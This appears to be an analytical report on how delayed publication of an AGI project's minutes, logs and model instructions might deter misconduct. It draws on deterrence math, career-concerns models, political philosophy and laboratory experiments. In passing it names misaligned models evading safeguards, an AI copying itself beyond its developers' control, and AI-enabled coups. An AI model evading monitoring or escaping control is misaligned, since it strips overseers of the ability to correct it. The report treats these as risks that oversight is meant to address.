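# Delayed Release and Automatic Declassification of AGI Project Records

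## What delayed release is and why an AGI project might need it

Delayed release means publishing a record after a waiting period that is set no later than when the record is made. Governments use it for cabinet papers and intelligence files, and some central banks use it for accounts of their meetings. An AGI project, meaning a private or public organisation that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), could use it too. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across nearly all cognitive work.

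Suppose such a project has trained a model good enough to do most of its own researchers' work. The leaders meet and decide to let the model automate the research that will produce its successor. They tell nobody outside the project. One of them objects that the safety team asked for two months with the model and has had two weeks, but the others overrule her. A secretary takes minutes. Everyone in the room knows that an archive will publish those minutes in five years, under a rule the project adopted at its founding. Does knowing this change what they decide?

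Such secrecy is plausible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the leaders of any AGI project will try to hide what they have while they use it to automate their research. The group guesses that a frontier capability now typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and it expects leaders to lengthen that gap for AGI. A few dozen people would then be checking whether the model was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. These are predictions, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers already use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, and increasingly so, with limited outside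 oversight.

### The terms

The lag is the time between a record's creation and its publication. In the case above it is five years, after which the minutes are published without anyone having to ask. States use a similar default for official secrets, called automatic declassification, under which secrecy ends at a set date unless someone acts to extend it. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's order on classified information, defines the term as declassification based solely on a date or event chosen by the official who classified the information, or on the end of a maximum period. The default matters because secrecy ends if officials do nothing, whereas under a freedom of information law a citizen has to ask for the information and an official can keep it secret by doing nothing.

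An event trigger releases records when something happens, such as a model's deployment, instead of on a set date. Its weakness is that the project may control the event. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A trigger that used this definition would never fire for the model in the opening case, because the project keeps it for its own research. The US order guards against a similar problem by requiring an agency that wants to hold information past the normal limit to propose either a date or an event that others can verify independently.

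A retention duty requires someone to keep a record, but not necessarily to publish it. According to *Accountability Capture* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires those responsible for high-risk systems to keep records of the systems' development, capabilities and limitations. The California law lets a developer redact its public safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. After that the developer may stop keeping the text and has no duty to publish it, whereas in the opening case the fifth year brings publication. Legislators can also tie retention to events. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers keep an unredacted audit report for as long as the model stayed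 available plus five years, according to the summary on LegiPlex.

These devices differ from an official history, for which a historian reads the records and chooses what to tell, usually for the institution that commissioned the work. The history may be honest and very good, but the leader who lost the argument about the safety team appears in it only if the historian includes her, and readers cannot check what the historian left out. In the minutes she appears with the reasons she gave that day, before anyone knew how things would turn out. Minutes are selective too, since a secretary decides what to write down, but full transcripts and machine logs are less so. The difference also affects how leaders behave, because they can hope to brief a historian later, but if they expect the record itself to be released, they can only hope to shape it as they speak.

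### What a project would keep secret, and for how long

Some motives do not justify secrecy. The AI Futures Project expects leaders to fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a forced shutdown. The order published by the Information Security Oversight Office bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. By that standard, fear of theft by a hostile state would be an acceptable reason for secrecy, but fear of a backlash would not. The acceptable reasons and how long they hold vary by type of record, and any figure for that time is a rough judgement.

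Decisions and dissents are the core record of a project's conduct. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sketches a project under the US government in which a board must approve the training of new models and any widening of their permissions, and technical staff can lodge formal dissents anonymously through a surrogate. Publishing such a board's minutes immediately would reveal the project's strategy to rivals, but that strategy would be out of date within a year or two. Delay also protects candour. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Leiden University, 2026) recounts that the UK government refused to disclose Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq, claiming that effective Cabinet government needed the secrecy. This reason for delay lasts as long as the speakers have careers to protect, perhaps five to ten years, and a dissenter's name may need to stay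 secret for longer than her argument. Delay cannot protect candour completely, because a dissenter knows at the time that her words will eventually be read.

Some safety test results stay sensitive much longer than others. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, at each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores on research benchmarks at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A benchmark score mainly shows rivals how far ahead the project is, and that information is out of date within months. An account of how to get past a model's safeguards stays dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw or retires the model. Details of how a model helped to design a pathogen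 may stay dangerous indefinitely. One test report can contain all three, so whoever releases it must be able to release some parts before others.

Outsiders could use logs of AI activity to check claims in the minutes. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how long their internal models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Developers could release summaries like these early, but the logs themselves contain passwords, trade secrets, employees' messages and traces of the monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues also warn that details of safeguards could help human attackers, and could help misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) evade the safeguards. A password stops being sensitive when someone changes it, and a monitoring method when a better one replaces it, probably within a few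 years. Personal information can stay sensitive for a lifetime, so redacting it works better than delaying the whole log for longer.

The case for keeping the instructions given to models secret for long is weak, and the public interest in them is strong. The AI Futures Project expects a small group to make choices in private, such as whether a model should lie for the greater good and whose side it should take if the government and the company's leaders come into conflict. Written instructions would show what the leaders chose and whether they had told a model to serve them personally. Attackers can search the exact wording for gaps and rivals can copy it, but both concerns fade once the model and its close descendants are retired. Retirement is therefore a natural event trigger, provided that someone outside the project can confirm it.

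Communications with government probably need the longest delay before release. The project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would include a geopolitics division with contingency plans for the theft of model weights, an adversary's AGI and threats of military action. Such papers can expose intelligence sources and negotiating positions for decades, whereas ordinary letters about contracts or regulation lose their sensitivity in a few years. The AI Futures Project predicts that even ill-intentioned leaders would involve the White House, because a president who shares the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. If so, some of the best evidence of misconduct would be in the files that there is most reason to keep closed.

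A project's algorithms, the methods it uses to train and run its models, give it a commercial and military advantage. That advantage lasts until rivals find the same method or a better one, which may take one to three years in such a fast-moving field. It is harder to set a release date for a method that makes a dangerous system much cheaper to build, because publishing it also helps people outside the competition. The reason to keep such a method secret lasts until defences exist, and nobody can predict when that will be.

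Model weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Unlike minutes, which describe what people did, published weights let anyone run the system, modify it and strip its safeguards. A project can give a full account of its conduct without publishing them. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that the public should know what the latest systems can do and be able to criticise the people in charge, but that terrorists should have no access to the weights. A duty to retain weights suits them better than a release date. If the project keeps them secure, investigators can later rerun a disputed test on the same model.

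Jeremy Bentham argued that every state secret reaches a point after which publicity no longer does the harm that justified the secrecy, while the good that publicity does never runs out. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, presents this as the theoretical basis of retrospective accountability and then attacks it. Nobody can predict when the harm will end, and Bentham himself conceded that hardly any limit can be set for defence and foreign relations. Sagar argues that the executive therefore has to judge each case, and that an abusive executive will decide that disclosure is still harmful. He concludes that declassification cannot be automatic. This conclusion seems too strong for most of the records above. A project can fix a release date for its board minutes in advance and accept that the date will sometimes prove a little early or late. The objection does hold for government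 communications and dangerous methods, where the question becomes who decides whether a record qualifies for an exemption, a ground for keeping it secret past its release date.

### What later publication is for

Publication after a delay can serve four purposes, and they pull the lag in different directions.

Correcting errors calls for a short delay. If the safety team in the opening case needed two months and got two weeks, outsiders can help only while the project can still stop. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to bear on a project's safety arguments, but this assumes outsiders have access at the time. Private access can provide some of the same benefit. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring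 of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Minutes from five years earlier would not have helped him. American Oversight, a US group that campaigns for access to government records, says that records that arrive after the officials concerned have left can be "of little value".

That is too sweeping when applied to history. Historians can wait decades, and they benefit from waiting if the participants write more freely for readers far in the future. They need a complete record, including the proposals that were never adopted and the warnings that proved wrong.

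Later publication may also make secrecy acceptable to the people kept outside. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two political theorists whom Sagar discusses, hold that a democracy may keep the details of a policy secret if the policy and the fact of the secrecy are both public and citizens can review the details afterwards. An AGI project could meet that test by announcing at the outset which records it keeps, who holds them and when they will be released. Sagar replies that some secrets lose their value as soon as anyone admits they exist, and that an unwilling executive will give only reasons too general to judge. His reply applies most strongly to a project whose existence is secret, because it cannot promise later release to anyone outside.

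The remaining purpose is deterring misconduct, which matters most for an AGI project because its errors may be impossible to undo. Sagar, borrowing from Tocqueville, observes that democracies learn from their mistakes but often too late, and a release rule that only informs people afterwards is open to the same criticism. Deterrence could act earlier, but only if the leaders in the opening case expect the minutes to survive and be released, and care in advance what readers will think of them. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. That finding may not carry over to records released after five years, which is a long time in a career and especially in AI, because an audit comes sooner and the auditor can report to the employee's boss.

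Three precedents offer evidence on the effects of delay. In August 1945, within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had made the atomic bomb, but most of the underlying records stayed secret. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Under the 25-year rule in the order published by the Information Security Oversight Office, classified US records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at the end of the year they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them, unless an exemption applies.

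## Theory: when disclosure years away can change conduct now

The leaders in the opening case have a reason to act differently only if the release of the minutes in five years would make them lose something they care about today. The strength of that reason depends on how much they would lose if the public found out, how likely readers are to find and understand the record, and how much the five-year wait reduces the loss.

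### A condition for deterrence

A leader considering some misconduct, such as cutting short a safety test to stay ahead of a rival, would gain an amount G from it. If the public found out, he would lose an amount S, which covers his job, fortune, standing and perhaps his freedom. If exposure were immediate and certain, he would hold back whenever G was smaller than S.

In practice exposure is neither. A secretary has to write the record, someone has to find the relevant page among thousands, and readers have to see what it means. Call the chance that all of this happens p, so that the expected loss is p times S. The wait then reduces it further. People mind a loss next year less than the same loss today, a later government or board may repeal the release rule, and the leader may die or retire beyond the reach of blame. If each year of lag leaves a fraction f of the expected loss, a lag of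 L years leaves f multiplied by itself L times. Delayed release then deters the misconduct when

G < p × f^L × S

To illustrate how fast the right-hand side falls, suppose the leader counts a loss one year away as 0.95 of the same loss today. Suppose also that each year the rule has a 0.97 chance of surviving and he has a 0.95 chance of remaining exposed to the consequences. The yearly factor f is the product of these three numbers, about 0.875, so the expected loss halves roughly every five years. The table sets p at 0.5 in the base case and changes one assumption at a time.

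| Lag | Expected loss as a share of S, base case | If the rule's yearly survival is 0.90 | If p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% | 41% | 79% |
| 5 years | 26% | 18% | 46% |
| 25 years | 2% | 0.3% | 3% |

If a few weeks' lead over a rival were worth 30% of everything the leader stood to lose, a one-year lag would deter him, but a five-year lag would narrowly fail to. Fuller minutes and a good index might raise p to 0.9, which would be enough for the five-year rule to deter him. That rule would then deter slightly more than a one-year rule with poor records, so a project that cannot shorten the lag can get much the same effect by improving its records. On any of these assumptions, a 25-year rule like the one for classified US records would barely deter a leader acting out of ordinary self-interest.

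Discounting understates how much some people care about their place in history. They may care as much about readers in 25 years as about readers next year, even if they don't expect to be alive then. Suppose that a fifth of S comes from this concern and that only the risk of repeal reduces that part. The expected loss is then about 6% of S instead of 2% at 25 years, and 29% instead of 26% at five years. Long lags probably work best on founders and heads of state who expect biographies. But a leader who is sure he will be admired for winning the race has little reason to fear release of the minutes at any lag.

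Misconduct in an organisation usually needs several people, so a release rule can work by deterring one person whose help the others need. An engineer with thirty years of work ahead of her has more to fear from release than a chairman close to retirement. If her chance of remaining exposed is 0.99 a year, her expected loss from a release at five years is 32% of S. This protection may not last. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators now depend on other people, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Such systems would have no careers for a later release to damage, so this deterrent would not work on them.

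### When success brings the power to cancel the release

The condition above assumes that the misconduct does not change the release rule. That may be wrong for a dominant project, because a leader who uses AGI to take control of a company or a state may also take control of the archive. In that case, the leader would face the penalty only if the takeover failed.

Let q be the chance that he succeeds. He gains G only in that case, so his expected gain is q times G. If the archive is out of his reach, he faces the same expected loss whether he succeeds or fails, and the rule deters him when q × G is less than p × f^L × S. If success lets him cancel the release, the loss applies only in the cases where he fails, and the condition becomes

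q × G < (1 − q) × p × f^L × S

With the same five-year lag and base-case numbers, and an 80% chance of success, the rule can outweigh a gain of up to 32% of S if he can't cancel the release, but only 6% if he can. At a 95% chance of success, the figures are 27% and about 1%. If he can cancel, the gain the rule can outweigh falls toward zero as q approaches one, however heavy the penalty. The rule therefore does least to restrain the people best placed to seize power, and for them G may be far larger than S anyway. Publication may add little even when the attempt fails, because a failed coup leaves plenty of evidence that prosecutors can use without waiting for an archive.

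The rule is a much stronger deterrent when cancellation is uncertain. If a successful leader has only an even chance of stopping the release, the largest gain the rule can outweigh rises from 6% to 19% of S in the 80% case. Keeping the records with a custodian he does not control would be one way to create that uncertainty.

A short lag also gives the leader less time to consolidate his power before the records are due for release. If he needs two years to do so, a one-year lag releases them while others can still act on them, but with a five-year lag he can decide whether to release them. The yearly factor does not capture this advantage of short lags.

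Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but replies that no one person could remove some of them, such as government oversight. It adds that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Both replies lend some support to a release rule. A leader who never comes close to controlling the state still has to expect the records to be released, and the rule may deter the early, smaller abuses that would have brought him closer.

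A leader can also escape the penalty without a coup. If the project skips its safety tests and nothing goes wrong, it may become rich, popular and important to the government. Its leaders would then have a good chance of getting an exemption from disclosure on security grounds. Even if the minutes come out, readers may forgive a gamble that paid off. Success therefore reduces the penalty but does not remove it.

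### Why observation improves preparation and reduces candour

Most people in a meeting are deciding how carefully to prepare and whether to voice a doubt, not planning misconduct. They want to look competent to the people who will decide their next job, a motive economists call career concerns.

Observation should make employees work harder, and Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that an employer who wants effort never loses by learning more about what an employee does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that this result can fail for experts, whose employer also wants honest judgement. In his model, the employer gains from seeing the consequences of an expert's choice but may lose from seeing the choice itself.

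His worked example translates easily to an AGI project. An evaluator tests a model that has a 50% chance of having a dangerous flaw. Half of all evaluators are good and half are bad. A good evaluator always detects a flaw if there is one, but her result on a sound model is a coin toss. A bad evaluator's result is a coin toss on any model. No one, including the evaluator, knows which kind she is. The board wants a correct verdict, and the evaluator wants the board to think she is good.

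Suppose the board learns only whether her verdict was right. Her best option is then to report her test result, which is right five times in eight. The board's belief that she is good rises from 1/2 to 3/5 after a correct verdict and falls to 1/3 after a wrong one.

If the board also sees the verdict and expects honest reports, correctly reporting a flaw raises its belief that the evaluator is good to 2/3. Passing a flawed model lowers that belief to zero, because a good evaluator never misses a flaw. On a sound model, either verdict leaves the belief at 1/2. An evaluator whose test found nothing can therefore expect a belief of 1/3 if she reports honestly and 5/9 if she claims to have found a flaw, so the board cannot rely on honest reports. In the outcome that remains, evaluators give the same verdict whatever their tests show. The verdict is right only half the time, and the board learns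 nothing about the model or the evaluator.

Here people are tempted to be too cautious. If readers associated ability with spotting breakthroughs that others had missed, the same motive would make people too bold. It is therefore hard to predict whether publishing an AGI project's minutes would push its staff towards alarm or optimism, because that depends on what they think future readers will consider good judgement.

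In Prat's model, revealing experts' choices does harm when one test result reflects much better on the evaluator than the other, so Prat does not conclude that employers should always hide those choices. If good evaluators also recognised sound models at least three-quarters of the time, evaluators would still report honestly, and the board would learn more about them by seeing their verdicts.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a two-member committee deciding whether to approve a risky project. Competent members always see the truth, while incompetent ones guess. Two competent members therefore never disagree, so outsiders who see a split can infer that at least one member is incompetent. If each member has a 50% chance of being competent, an outsider should raise that estimate to 60% after seeing them agree and lower it to 33% after seeing them disagree. Both members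 thus gain by hiding their disagreement once they have decided, including the one who lost the argument.

This can also distort the decision. If approval needs both votes, an approval implies that the members agreed, while a refusal may mean they were divided. On the same assumptions, an outsider who sees only the decision should estimate a 60% chance that each member is competent after an approval, and about 45% after a refusal. A board whose members must all agree before a new training run can start would therefore have a reputational reason to approve it. Visser and Swank still favour unanimity when members cannot misrepresent what they know, because it gives the decisive vote to the member who cares least about reputation.

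Secrecy does not remove the pressure to agree, since some of the people whose opinion matters are in the room. Visser and Swank recall that President Kennedy's advisers secretly discussed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and that several of them had serious doubts. Arthur Schlesinger later admitted that he hesitated to object because others might think it presumptuous for a college professor to challenge the heads of great institutions. The objector in the opening case risks the same disapproval from her colleagues, whatever the archive does later.

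Observation can also make compromise harder. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators whose skill their employers cannot judge directly. When the employers watch the whole negotiation, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to pass for skilled ones, which makes delay and breakdown more likely. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) develops a related model of open and closed bargaining, and finds support for it in eighteenth-century disputes over opening parliaments to the public and in the more recent dispute over the EU's Council of Ministers. An AGI project would face this problem when its safety and research divisions bargained over computing power, or when the company bargained with a government.

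Committees may also evade observation. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) argues that members who must deliberate in public will hold a private meeting first. There they can speak openly and reach a decision, then present a united front at the official meeting. The public record of the official meeting may be complete, but it leaves out the discussion that produced the decision.

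### What a lag does to each effect

People want to look competent to those who will read their records, and this has two effects. They prepare better because a reader may notice poor preparation (the discipline effect), and they suppress unusual views because a reader may take them as a sign of poor judgement (the conformity effect). Delaying release should weaken both effects, because people care less now about their reputation with distant future readers.

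A small addition to Prat's example shows how much a delay can matter. His evaluator cares only about her reputation, so postponing publication would weaken that motive but not make her honest. Suppose she also attaches a value v to a correct verdict, and a weight w to her reputation. When her test finds nothing, an honest verdict is right two times in three and a false alarm one time in three, so honesty gains her v/3. It also loses her 2w/9 in reputation, because the belief about her is 1/3 rather than 5/9. If publication is immediate, she reports honestly when v is more than two-thirds of w. A five-year lag at the yearly factor of 0.875 cuts the weight on reputation by about half, which lowers that threshold to about one-third of w.

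The same halving applies to preparation. If reputation is her only reason to do extra work, the most effort she will accept under a five-year lag is about half what she would accept under immediate publication. Delay alone therefore increases candour but reduces diligence, and a lag improves the balance between them only if it does more than postpone disclosure.

Delay can give readers more evidence for judging a decision. Prat also examined what happens when the employer may or may not observe the consequences of a choice. If the employer is more likely to observe them, the choice itself can be disclosed more openly before the expert starts to conform, because a false verdict is more likely to count against her. He infers that organisations should not reveal a decision before its consequences are visible, and notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, withholds the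 papers behind a decision until officials have carried it out. A delay of some years would usually meet this standard, but it would reduce the pressure to conform without removing it. In the evaluator example, the board always learns the truth about the model, and the evaluator is still tempted to claim a flaw. Some consequences also stay hidden. If a project skips a test and the model behaves well, readers may never learn whether the test would have found anything.

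A delay also changes who reads the minutes of a meeting. By the time they are published, an executive who resented an objection may have left, and events may have proved the objector right. An objector who expects this has a reason to speak that she would not have if the minutes stayed secret forever, and it may partly offset the pressure from her colleagues. People who expect events to prove them wrong have a reason to stay quiet, but they are also the least confident in what they would have said.

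The lag also affects what goes into the record, because people have less reason to move a conversation elsewhere if its publication is far off. Suppose p is 0.3 under a one-year lag, because members settle the difficult points in private beforehand, and 0.6 under a five-year lag. The expected loss from misconduct is then 26% of S at one year and 31% at five, so the longer lag deters more. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a longer lag can deter more than a shorter one, and why the best lag depends on how easily people can avoid the record. Swank and colleagues, however, regard the five-year lag on Federal Reserve transcripts as only a small step towards openness.

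All this assumes that people trust the secrecy as well as the eventual release. Prat finds that an employer is most tempted to look at an expert's choice in the cases where it would have been wise to promise not to. Journalists, legislators and new owners may want an AGI project's minutes early, for good reasons. If staff expect one of them to succeed, they will speak as though the minutes would be published immediately.

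### Publicity and secrecy limited in time

Philosophers have asked when secrecy is legitimate, a separate question from whether it produces good decisions. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would provoke general resistance and so defeat its purpose. An AGI project could announce that it keeps its model weights locked away, but it could hardly announce that it cuts safety testing whenever a rival draws close and conceals this from the government. Kant's test allows a good deal of secrecy because it applies to the principle behind an action and not to operational details.

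The test is a thought experiment, so a leader can easily persuade himself that his principles would pass. Jeremy Bentham wanted an actual public. In his essay on publicity, written for legislative assemblies around the time of the French Revolution, he argued that people in power face constant temptation and that the most reliable check on them is knowing that others are watching, which is close to the deterrence condition above. He allowed exceptions where publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people needlessly, or punish the guilty too harshly. Delayed release falls between the two philosophers' positions, because it gives the leader a real audience, as Bentham wanted, but one that arrives so late that he can discount it.

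Kant also saw that his test works in only one direction. He wrote that a principle is not just merely because it can survive publicity, since someone with decisive power has no need to hide his principles. A project with a large enough lead could publish everything without changing its conduct, because nobody could resist it. A right to read its minutes is therefore much less useful to people who have lost the power to act on what they learn.

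Dennis Thompson discusses the conflict between accountability and effective policy in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Disclosing the details can make a policy fail even if citizens would approve of it, but they cannot approve of a policy they know nothing about. He proposes limiting how long the secrecy lasts or withholding only the details, and the test he devised with Amy Gutmann combines the two. In either case, he insists, the decision to keep something secret must itself be open to public debate. If an AGI project's release schedule went through such a debate before the project adopted it, citizens would have a say in how long the records stay closed, which they do not have when a company keeps quiet and opens its files decades later.

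Rahul Sagar objects that abusive officials will prolong the secrecy, and a similar problem arises earlier in the process. *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) argues that courts and legislators depend for their information on the executive they are supposed to check, and that in practice much exposure of wrongdoing comes from insiders who leak. The people being judged therefore have a large influence on p in the deterrence condition. This is a serious problem for a rule that relies on minutes the leaders themselves approve. It is less serious if part of the record comes from machine logs or independent observers, and a published schedule would at least let outsiders notice when a scheduled file did not arrive.

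Frank discussion is part of what makes a decision legitimate, so the conformity effect also bears on the philosophical case for publicity. *Why the deliberative ideal justifies publicity* grants that publicity may lower the quality of discussion but denies that this is a sufficient reason to restrict it. It suggests political equality as a better standard for choosing between open and closed discussion. An AGI project does poorly by that standard, because a few dozen people would be deciding matters that affect everyone. A lag that protects their candour for a few years is easier to defend than permanent secrecy, which would leave everyone else without any say.

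### Decisions that cannot be undone

Judging a policy afterwards makes the most sense when citizens can still change it. If minutes released after five years show that a government set a tariff for corrupt reasons, voters can remove the people responsible and parliament can repeal the tariff. But suppose the leaders in the opening case were wrong to trust their model, and it trained a successor that copied itself beyond their control. The minutes would show who had objected and who had overruled her, but they would not help anyone recover the successor.

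The deterrence condition also leaves out the size of such a harm. It compares the leader's gain with his own loss, but the harm to others has no upper limit, while he can lose only his career, wealth and reputation. A rule that deterred nine in ten reckless decisions would be inadequate if the tenth could not be reversed, even though the same rate would be a great success in most fields.

A large enough disaster may also remove the penalty by leaving no working archive, court or readership to impose it. If such a disaster has probability d, a leader who can cancel the release after succeeding faces the penalty with probability 1 − q − d. That is 30% when the chance of success is 50% and the chance of disaster is 20%. Under the five-year lag, the rule can then outweigh a gain of about 15% of S, compared with 26% without the risk of disaster. The leader may hold back because he would suffer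 in the disaster too, but the release rule adds nothing to that restraint.

Despite these arguments, delayed release still has some use for irreversible decisions. Any deterrent effect it has comes before the decision, and a record of one near miss may prevent another. But the main protection has to come from someone who can see the evidence at the time and has the authority to block the decision. Readers of the released records can later check whether that person did the job.

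### Rivals who need to know now

Competing projects may each be willing to slow down if the others do, but then each needs to know what the others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In one version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag.

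A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race unseen until the disclosure lag ends. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a two-year lag lets the firm gain a lead equal to one year's work at full speed, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too. Fudenberg and Koh find that the lag matters at intermediate levels of risk, where a slowdown holds only if the lag is short enough. When the risk is very low, no slowdown holds at any lag, and when it is very high, each firm can restrain itself however long the lag is.

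Suppose, for illustration, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, that both firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and that safety again moves at half speed. By their formula, if getting ahead of safety brings a 6% yearly chance of disaster, a slowdown can hold with a lag of up to about two years. At 8%, the limit is about eight years, so the result is very sensitive to the risk. The model probably overstates the lag a slowdown can withstand, because it lets the slower firm go on competing however far behind it falls, whereas a lead in AGI might end the competition within months.

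*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines firms deciding whether to stop altogether. If monitoring is very poor, news that one firm has stopped reaches the other too late for it to stop in time, and both may keep racing until the disaster happens. Better monitoring prevents that outcome, though each firm would then prefer to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in each firm could report on its progress before deployment, which would shorten or remove the information lag.

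Minutes released after five years cannot do this. They could still make lying riskier, because a leader who falsely assures a rival today that his project has paused would know that its records will one day contradict him. Leaders would discount that threat like any other, and the same exception applies to a leader whose lie wins the race.

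## Laboratory experiments on delayed sanctions and observed committees

The deterrence condition assumes that people mind a penalty less the later it comes. The career-concerns models assume that people hide their doubts from anyone judging their ability. Both assumptions are hard to check in a real institution, where a new publication rule may coincide with a new chairman or a crisis, and outsiders don't know how able the members are. Experimenters can hold these factors constant and change only the delay or the degree of observation, though usually for small sums and over short periods.

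### Delayed punishment

In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021) separated the wait to learn whether one has been caught from the wait for the punishment, two delays that usually occur together. At a Harvard laboratory, 296 people, not all of them students, tried to guess a card from a pack of 32. A correct guess earned $1 and a wrong one 40 cents. In four of the 28 rounds, they could cheat by looking at the card first. To make cheating feel wrong, the experimenters picked one participant at random at the end of each session and took $5 from a donation to Doctors without Borders for each time that person had cheated.

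People who cheated had a 25% chance of being caught. Those who were caught paid a $1 fine and sat out a round. The four groups differed only in timing.

| When participants learned whether they were caught | When the punishment came | Share of opportunities on which they cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 1 round after cheating | 38.2% |
| Same round | 3 rounds after | 53.2% |
| 2 rounds later | 3 rounds after | 50.4% |
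| 2 rounds later | 5 rounds after | 37.5% |

Cheating rose with a moderate delay, then fell back to its starting level with the longest delay. Repeat cheating followed the same pattern and was lowest under the longest delay. If people simply discounted later penalties, the longest delay should have produced the most cheating.

The statistical support for this is moderate. Both extreme groups cheated less than the group that learned the outcome at once but waited for the punishment, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.02 (the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if timing had no effect). The comparisons with the other intermediate group gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.09 and 0.07. None of the four differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study compares several pairs of groups. When the team analysed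 men and women separately, the effect was significant only among women.

The cause is also unclear. The paper's introduction recommends pairing any delay with the dread of not knowing, but its conclusion treats the delay alone as the more likely explanation. The experiment cannot separate the two, because everyone who waited five rounds for punishment had also waited to learn whether they were caught. Participants all collected their money at the end of the session, so a delayed fine reduced their earnings by the same amount and at the same time as an immediate one. Only the suspension took effect later, by a few minutes.

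*Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments* (Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which students in Trento faced a much longer wait. Each of 52 students earned €20 for solving crosswords, owed €6 of it in tax, and put whatever they chose to pay in an envelope. An experimenter then rolled a die, which gave each envelope a one-in-six chance of being opened. Evaders whose envelopes he opened had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. He rolled the die immediately for about half the students and three weeks later for the rest. When the roll was immediate, 28% paid in full, compared with 59% when they had to wait.

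Muehlbacher and colleagues suggest that students paid to spare themselves three weeks of worry. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, similarly propose that people would rather be punished at once than wait for it. If so, waiting is part of the penalty, and the deterrence condition leaves it out. But the result does not refute discounting. At the yearly factor of 0.875 used earlier, a three-week delay reduces the expected loss by less than 1%, which a little worry could outweigh. Over five years the reduction is about half, and nobody knows whether a leader would keep worrying that long. The students also knew the exact date of the audit, which may have kept it on their minds. A fixed release date would give leaders the same certainty about timing, but an event trigger would not.

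A second tax experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016) had 126 students in Vienna pay tax in 22 rounds, with about a 15% chance of an audit. Some learned after every round whether an audit had taken place, and others only at the end of the half-hour session. The students who had to wait paid 69% of the tax they owed, and the others paid 51%. Most of this gap developed gradually, as the students with immediate feedback paid less and less. Kogler and colleagues think that people tend to overestimate a rare event they have only read about, but come to dismiss it after many rounds without seeing it.

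A new release rule would begin in the same way. For five years an AGI project's leaders would know the rule only from its description. They would then see how publication had affected their predecessors, and if it had done little, the deterrent might fade. The Vienna students who waited for feedback also rated the tax authorities as less fair, at 4.7 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.4. Such resentment could undermine a release rule, which depends on staff willingly keeping full records.

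In all three experiments, the penalty was too low for the deterrence condition to predict honesty. A card player who cheated gained 58 cents on average and faced an expected penalty of about 36 cents. An Italian student who paid no tax gained €6 and faced an expected penalty of €3. Anyone who cared only about money would have cheated whatever the timing of the penalty, so the delays must have worked on people who were already reluctant to cheat, out of conscience, caution or dread. Delays may have less effect on a leader who thinks he is about to win the race to AGI.

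Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that timing matters less than many experts believe. When Dušek and Traxler surveyed crime researchers for *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024), 48% said swiftness plays a major role in deterrence, though 35% knew of no evidence on the question. Dušek and Traxler persuaded a local authority near Prague to randomly assign speeding tickets to be sent either within four days or later, typically after two to four weeks. They also studied an earlier backlog that had delayed tickets by up to three months. Drivers became 34% to 44% less likely to speed after getting a ticket, and sending it sooner or later made no reliable difference. These drivers were reacting to a punishment they had already received, so the study does not show how people behave while they expect one.

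Drivers were 7% to 9% less likely to pay their fines on time when the ticket arrived a month or more late. Dušek and Traxler attribute this to drivers inferring that enforcement was lax. An archive that released its first files late could give an AGI project's staff the same impression.

### Committees whose members want to look able

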